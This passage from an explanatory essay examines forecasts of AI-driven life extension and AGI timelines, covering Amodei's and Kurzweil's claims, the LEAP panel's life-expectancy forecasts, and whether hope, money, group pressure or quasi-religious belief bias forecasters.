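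That works for a drug that quickly lowers the risk of death. A drug that only slowed ageing would be much harder to test. If it halved how fast that risk rises, patients would have a 2.1% risk after a year instead of 2.2%, a difference too small for a small trial to detect. After ten years, their risk would be 3.3% instead of 5.2%. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, but the vaccine trials could count infections within weeks.

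Amodei knows this, and suggests that a reliable biological marker of ageing may be the most important missing tool. It would let researchers see whether a drug worked without waiting for people to die. But a drug might improve a marker without lengthening life, so researchers would have to follow patients for years at least once to find out whether the marker can be trusted. Treatments that repair damage instead of slowing it might show results sooner, which is one advantage of de Grey's approach.

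### Can AI break the trend?

Supporters of life extension reply that demographers are extrapolating from the wrong kind of medicine. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that doctors have so far treated the diseases of old age and not their cause. Now that companies are trying to treat ageing itself, the writer expects decades of effort to achieve much more than the old approach did.

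This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats past trends as a law of nature. Someone in 1800 who predicted future travel speeds from the speed of horses would have been wrong about trains. But although past trends can't rule out a breakthrough, this doesn't show that one is coming, let alone by 2032. The same writer admits that none of the new treatments has yet reached patients widely.

Amodei gives a more detailed reason to expect faster progress. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make these discoveries again and again, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.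 Amodei thinks that millions of brilliant AIs working as researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often.

He doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He is therefore less optimistic than people who expect a superintelligence to cure every disease almost immediately. The same limits on the speed of research apply to Kurzweil's predicted dates.

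The weakest step in his argument is the claim that a century of progress would raise the human lifespan to 150. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would be "on trend". But as he acknowledges, the earlier doubling came mostly from preventing premature deaths, especially among children. At America's pace since 1946, another century of progress would add about 17 years and raise life expectancy to 96. Compressing that century into a decade would be a remarkable achievement for AI, but life expectancy would still be 54 years short of 150.

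During that decade death rates would fall by about 15% a year, which is faster than escape velocity requires. People would briefly stop getting closer to death as they aged. When the backlog of ordinary discoveries ran out, they would start getting closer to it again, unless AI had also learned to slow or repair ageing, which compressing ordinary progress can't achieve by itself. Amodei notes that some turtles live for 200 years. This suggests that slower ageing is biologically possible, but it doesn't show how to achieve it in humans or how long that would take.

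At Davos he said that if people would take 100 years to double the human lifespan, and AI could do a century's work in five to ten years, then the doubling could come that soon. He is an expert on AI, but demographers reject his biological premise that people could double the lifespan in a century.

### What does the forecasting panel expect?

In June and July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast American period life expectancy in 2100 under different assumptions about how quickly AI would progress by 2030. The experts' median forecast was 85 years if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

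| | Life expectancy in 2100 | Average yearly fall in death rates needed |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 85 | 0.7% |
| The trend since 1946 continues | 92 | 1.6% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 95 | 2.0% |
| Death rates fall by 10% a year from 2032 | about 150 | 10% |

The last column uses the 10% rule, so its figures are approximate. The bottom row shows what would happen if Kurzweil were right about 2032 and every American got the treatments.

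With slow AI progress, experts expect life expectancy to rise only about half as fast as it has since 1946, which fits the demographers' view that gains are getting harder. With rapid progress, they expect it to rise slightly faster than it has since 1946. The two forecasts differ by ten years, so the experts think AI will matter a great deal. But even in the higher forecast, death rates fall only a fifth as fast as escape velocity requires.

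LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate AI, but that can't easily explain their answer, because they gave it on the assumption that AI would progress rapidly. They could still be wrong about what such AI would do for medicine, since they specialise in AI rather than ageing and nobody has seen a superhuman AI attempt biology. The median also doesn't show how many panelists expected a much higher figure.

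Their reasons were as much social as scientific. Many expected richer Americans to get most of the benefit. Others noted that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so the United States could gain years by catching up, without slowing ageing.

The panel's forecasts for tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria show that a treatment can exist without reaching the people who need it. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Experts expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 even if it is rapid. Many panelists doubted that new drugs would make much difference soon, because the deaths continue where people are poor and health systems are weak. Amodei, by contrast, says that medicines generally reach people once someone has developed them.

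## Do hopes, money or group pressure distort these forecasts?

Ray Kurzweil predicts that medicine will reach longevity escape velocity when he is about 84, just in time to save him. Critics of AI and longevity forecasts distrust such coincidences. They suspect that forecasters predict what they hope for, copy like-minded friends, follow something close to a religion, and promote their own financial interests.

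Hopes, money and group pressure probably each distort some forecasts, but researchers have usefully measured only the effects of hopes and money. They found little sign that people adjust their forecasts so that human-level AI arrives in time to save their own lives. They also found that researchers working on AGI expected human-level AI about twenty years sooner than other AI researchers, though better knowledge might explain part of that gap.

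### Does AI arrive just in time?

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected as many public predictions as she could find of when this would become possible. She then compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that they matched in every case. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

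Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned her observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), naming it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the Maes-Garreau law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. People often state it more strongly, claiming that forecasters place the Singularity just before their own deaths.

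Kelly's list of predictions supports only the weaker version. About half the predictors expected the Singularity within their lifetimes, but Kelly assumed that they would all live to 100. Under that assumption, a 35-year-old's prediction counts as within their lifetime if it falls in the next 65 years, as most proposed dates do.

The list was also unreliable. Kelly gave 2004 as Nick Bostrom's date, although Bostrom's estimate covered the whole century and beyond. For Yudkowsky he used 2005, the early end of a range. He listed the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky under 2070, but Minsky had also said that it might take from 5 to 500 years. People who expect the Singularity in two centuries seldom announce it, so a list of public predictions will contain too many early dates.

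Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version on a larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Researchers at MIRI had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In 55 cases, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of those predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after death, about 17% would have fallen within five years of it.

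Under the Maes-Garreau law, people expect AI to arrive just before they die, so a 70-year-old would expect it in about ten years and a 30-year-old in about fifty. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and the predicted wait, where −1 would be a perfect match with the law and 0 would mean no relationship. Older people expected AI very slightly sooner, but not by enough to matter.

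The law may still hold for other predictions. Human-level AI wouldn't by itself save anyone from death, so AI Impacts suggests that hope would have more influence on predictions about uploading or the Singularity, which Maes and Kelly had studied. Hope should influence predictions about ageing even more. Kurzweil's date fits the law well, but Aubrey de Grey's doesn't. Under the range he gave in 2004, he would be between 66 and 141 when effective treatments arrived. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a large collection of longevity forecasts.

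Kelly also had an explanation that doesn't involve hope. He thought people struggle to picture the world after their own deaths, so they place anything they can picture within their lifetimes. Whatever the cause, the strong version of the law would lead old people to predict AI too early and could lead young people to predict it too late.

Hope is a poor explanation for rationalists' forecasts. Yudkowsky once wanted to bring about the Singularity as soon as possible, but now expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Kurzweil, who looks forward to human-level AI, and Kokotajlo, who fears it, have given similar dates for it, around 2029. AI Impacts proposed making this comparison more systematically, by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Fear might distort forecasts too, if frightened people look harder for signs of danger.

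### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. In 34 of the 95 predictions, human-level AI was expected in 16 to 25 years. That is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but far enough away that any mistake won't be pointed out until the predictor's career is nearly over. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

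Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, treating a record of how each prediction was justified as a record of who was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups, which helps explain why the groups looked alike.

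Armstrong then repeated the analysis with better categories. AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. The samples were tiny, but the people most invested in AGI seem to be the most likely to predict human-level AI in that range.

Forecasters can keep predicting the same wait without being biased. The expected wait for a radioactive atom to decay, for example, stays the same for as long as the atom hasn't decayed. But if people would have answered "about twenty years" in any decade, their answer is very weak evidence of when AI will arrive. It could also be wrong in either direction, since twenty years was much too short in 1960 and may be too long now.

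Recent forecasts fit the joke less well. In AI Impacts' surveys, the wait that researchers expected fell by more than half between 2016 and 2024. The AI Futures Project's latest date, 2027, doesn't fit the joke at all, because people who mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment wouldn't choose next year, even in a forecast that allows for a deliberate slowdown.

### Do people join the groups that agree with them?

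Someone who expects AGI in ten years has a strong reason to work on it, while someone who expects it in a hundred will probably do something else. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public predictions that different kinds of people have made since 2000.

| Group | Number of predictions | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
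| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. She considered three explanations. AGI researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, as most people are. They may know something that other researchers haven't learned yet. Or they may have chosen the field because they already expected AGI soon. Each explanation would produce a similar graph, so she couldn't tell from the data which was right, but she found it hard to believe that the choice of field played no part.

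Selection can create a large gap even if everyone is sensible and equally well informed. Suppose a thousand students guess when AGI will arrive, with guesses spread evenly between 2030 and 2100. The median is 2065. If only those who guessed 2045 or earlier go to work on AGI, the median in the field will be about 2037. A survey of only people in the field will then give a date about 28 years earlier than the median for all the students.

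AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts a rough limit on this bias. Selection probably can't account for more than the whole gap between groups' forecasts, so it shifts AGI researchers' dates earlier by at most about two decades relative to those of other AI researchers. AI researchers' dates may in turn be several decades too early compared with everyone else's, though that figure depends on six people. Because 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, the bias would make the published dates too early.

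Newer evidence suggests that selection has less effect on surveys of AI experts in general. LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than its experts did. If selection were the main reason experts give early dates, the superforecasters should have given later ones, because they didn't choose a career in AI. But LEAP's experts are a broad group, so this comparison can't rule out a strong effect among the few people who forecast AGI full-time.

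After people join a group, they also learn from one another. Giving weight to a well-informed colleague is reasonable, as Kokotajlo did when he lengthened one of his estimates partly out of respect for Lifland's view. But outsiders are misled if they count the resulting forecasts as independent. Suppose nine forecasters' own estimates average 2045, and each moves halfway towards a famous colleague's date of 2029. Their average becomes 2037, and an outsider would see ten forecasters who mostly agree, although much of the agreement comes from one person.

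Among 822 respondents to LessWrong's 2011 survey, those with closer ties to the community expected the Singularity sooner and were more likely to give a date at all. The analysis measured ties by length of membership, votes received on the site and how much of its core reading people had done. Closer members may have persuaded one another, or people who already expected an early Singularity may have stayed longer. Closer members also gave cryonics a lower chance of working, so they weren't simply more hopeful about technology. The published analysis doesn't give the difference in expected dates in years.

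*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, examines how the wider AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. It describes a typical path in which a student joins a reading group, follows debates on the community's forums and takes a job at an AI company, while still relying on the same forums for research. The researchers consider forecasting one of four activities that hold the community together. The other three are forums and career advice, safety research, and prize competitions. Their account explains how a shared mistake could spread, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are mistaken.

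Expecting AGI soon can also lead researchers to skip outside review that might test that expectation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Many safety researchers therefore publish on LessWrong instead of submitting their work for academic review. When the AI professor David Krueger asked why, one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

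Academic review takes months, and Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly leave the job to ChatGPT. LessWrong often provides faster and more detailed criticism. Lifland used the site to answer titotal's critique of AI 2027 and admit mistakes, which suggests that the field doesn't punish all dissent. But titotal already followed the debate closely, and an expert unfamiliar with LessWrong might have found different faults.

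Group pressure can also push dates later. Until recently most academics dismissed the alignment community as "very fringe", in Krueger's words, so a young professor who predicted AGI within ten years risked her reputation. After the AI boom of the 1980s collapsed, some older researchers avoided making any predictions because they feared more broken promises would damage the field. Nobody has measured how many early forecasts these researchers kept to themselves.

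Some pressure within the community is about policy, not dates. In 2025 several former Epoch AI staff founded Mechanize, a start-up meant to speed up the automation of work. An activist publicly called one of the founders a traitor, although others in effective altruism defended the founder. A forecaster who saw that might hesitate to say that faster progress would be safe, but would have less reason to change her predicted date for AGI.

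### Is it a religion?

Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics used to view alignment researchers with the suspicion people have of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. An essay in The Kenyon Review makes the comparison more literally. It describes the Singularity as a god that people make for themselves, infinitely intelligent and spread throughout the universe, with Kurzweil as its prophet and immortality as its promise.

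In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues more broadly that visions of superintelligence, space colonies and endless life let technology billionaires present the growth of their companies as a moral duty. His chapter on Kurzweil, "Machines of Loving Grace", quotes Kurzweil as saying that his own death before 2029 "would be a setback", a way of talking about death that is rare outside religion.

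The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer the best-known theory of where these ideas come from. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmism is close to Extropianism.

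Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that racism, ableism and other prejudices remain common among people trying to build it. In their view, developers talk about safety and benefit to humanity to avoid responsibility for the harm they cause. They want researchers to build systems that do well-defined tasks and that people can test for safety, instead of a machine that supposedly knows everything.

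Torres also wrote the attack on e/acc in Truthdig, describing the quarrel between accelerationists and longtermists as a "family dispute". Both groups want civilisation to grow as large as possible and spread through space. On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would put them an inch apart and researchers concerned with AI's present harms about three feet away.

Brennan agrees in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, for example, both believe that human minds aren't unique and that AI will greatly shape the future. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common, but voters still need to know how the parties differ. Yudkowsky wants to halt the research that Andreessen wants to speed up. Many people also accept only one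 or two of the acronym's seven sets of ideas, such as effective altruists who worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism.

Brennan argues that the dispute is mainly about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Longtermist values don't determine when someone expects AGI, since a person who cares about trillions of future people could just as easily expect it in 2100 as in 2030.

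Brennan isn't troubled by the comparison with religion either, since atheists have long looked for meaning in trying to improve the world. That answers the charge that the community's hopes are sinister, but people who find meaning in a prediction may still be slow to give it up.

If these forecasts work like religious prophecies, we would expect forecasters to set early dates, because a distant apocalypse inspires less devotion, and to set new ones when the old ones pass. Kurzweil has moved his date for longevity escape velocity later, and from 2022 to early 2026 Kokotajlo kept estimating that AGI was about five years away. But the AI Futures Project publishes its reasons and has moved its dates in both directions as new measurements came in. MIRI's story also differs from most prophecies in that believers die with everyone else. No one has measured how much quasi-religious belief shifts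 these forecasts.

Even if the comparison is apt, a belief's origin doesn't show whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the idea because it sounded like the creation story in Genesis, but astronomers settled the matter with telescopes. People can likewise check some parts of an AI forecast, such as METR's time horizons or a company's revenue, whatever the forecaster's motives. Motives matter more for the parts that depend on personal judgement, and AI 2027's takeoff forecast relied on many such judgements.

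### Who gains from a short timeline?

Most people who make public forecasts about AI have something to gain from being believed, but they don't all have the same interests.

| Who | What they could gain | Where this would push their forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies and their investors | Funding, customers and recruits | AGI soon, with risks the company can manage |
| Accelerationist founders and investors | Fewer regulations and more buyers | Great benefits, little danger and no sudden takeoff |
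| Safety groups that rely on donors | Grants and political influence | AGI soon, with severe risks |
| Critics of the AI industry | Readers, grants and reputation | AGI far away or impossible |

The heads of AI companies expected AGI in two to five years when 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, reviewed their forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The review notes that these people got their jobs partly by being bullish about AI and want to raise money. But they also see new models before anyone else, and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. 80,000 Hours guessed that progress would be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. This guess is one of the few attempts to estimate the size of this bias.

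Companies can distort the debate through what they choose to publish, without anyone lying. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to get approval to publish claims about how good AI would be than claims about its downsides. Another former employee said policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, so researchers avoided projects they might not be able to publish. Outsiders then see a selection of results that makes AI look better than it is.

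An investor who buys shares in an AI company risks money on the forecast, but this is limited evidence that the investor believes it, because the shares will also rise if other people come to believe in AGI, even if it never arrives. Company leaders can also profit from frightening forecasts. Transformer accuses them of warning that AI may be catastrophic and then presenting themselves as the good guys who must build it first.

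Guillaume Verdon and Andreessen have different incentives. Verdon runs a computing company and Andreessen invests in technology, so both benefit if governments leave AI alone. A forecast of sudden superintelligence would give governments a reason to step in, so Verdon's doubts about a fast takeoff serve his interests, though he also bases them on years of technical work. Neither he nor Andreessen has published a date for AGI that anyone could check for bias.

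Safety groups depend heavily on people who already fear AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer. A group that concluded AGI was fifty years away would find it harder to raise money from such a donor. The funders and researchers also live and work in the same few places, and many are friends or couples. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so it was criticising a community that its main donor supports.

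Yudkowsky had concluded by about 2003 that AI was dangerous, long before Open Philanthropy gave his institute, MIRI, millions of dollars. Safety researchers now have more sources of funding than they used to. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post about the field's history, reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Its figures also suggest that researchers don't simply follow grants. Interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as you would expect from its roughly $1 million in grants.

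Nobody can tell from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 how much money affects forecasts, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised large sums to effective altruism and longtermist causes through the Future Fund, which closed after the collapse. If forecasters had been shaping their predictions to attract his money, they might have predicted later dates once it was gone. AI researchers predicted earlier dates over the following year, but the release of ChatGPT could have outweighed any effect of the lost funding.

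Forecasts that go against the forecaster's interests deserve some extra trust. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their predicted dates later, soon after the scenario "AI 2027" had made them famous. Forecasters who cared only about publicity would probably not have done that, although admitting a mistake can also improve their reputation. Amodei's call for speed limits is less clear, because limits might protect Anthropic's lead, but a chief executive who cared only about the share price would probably not have asked for them.
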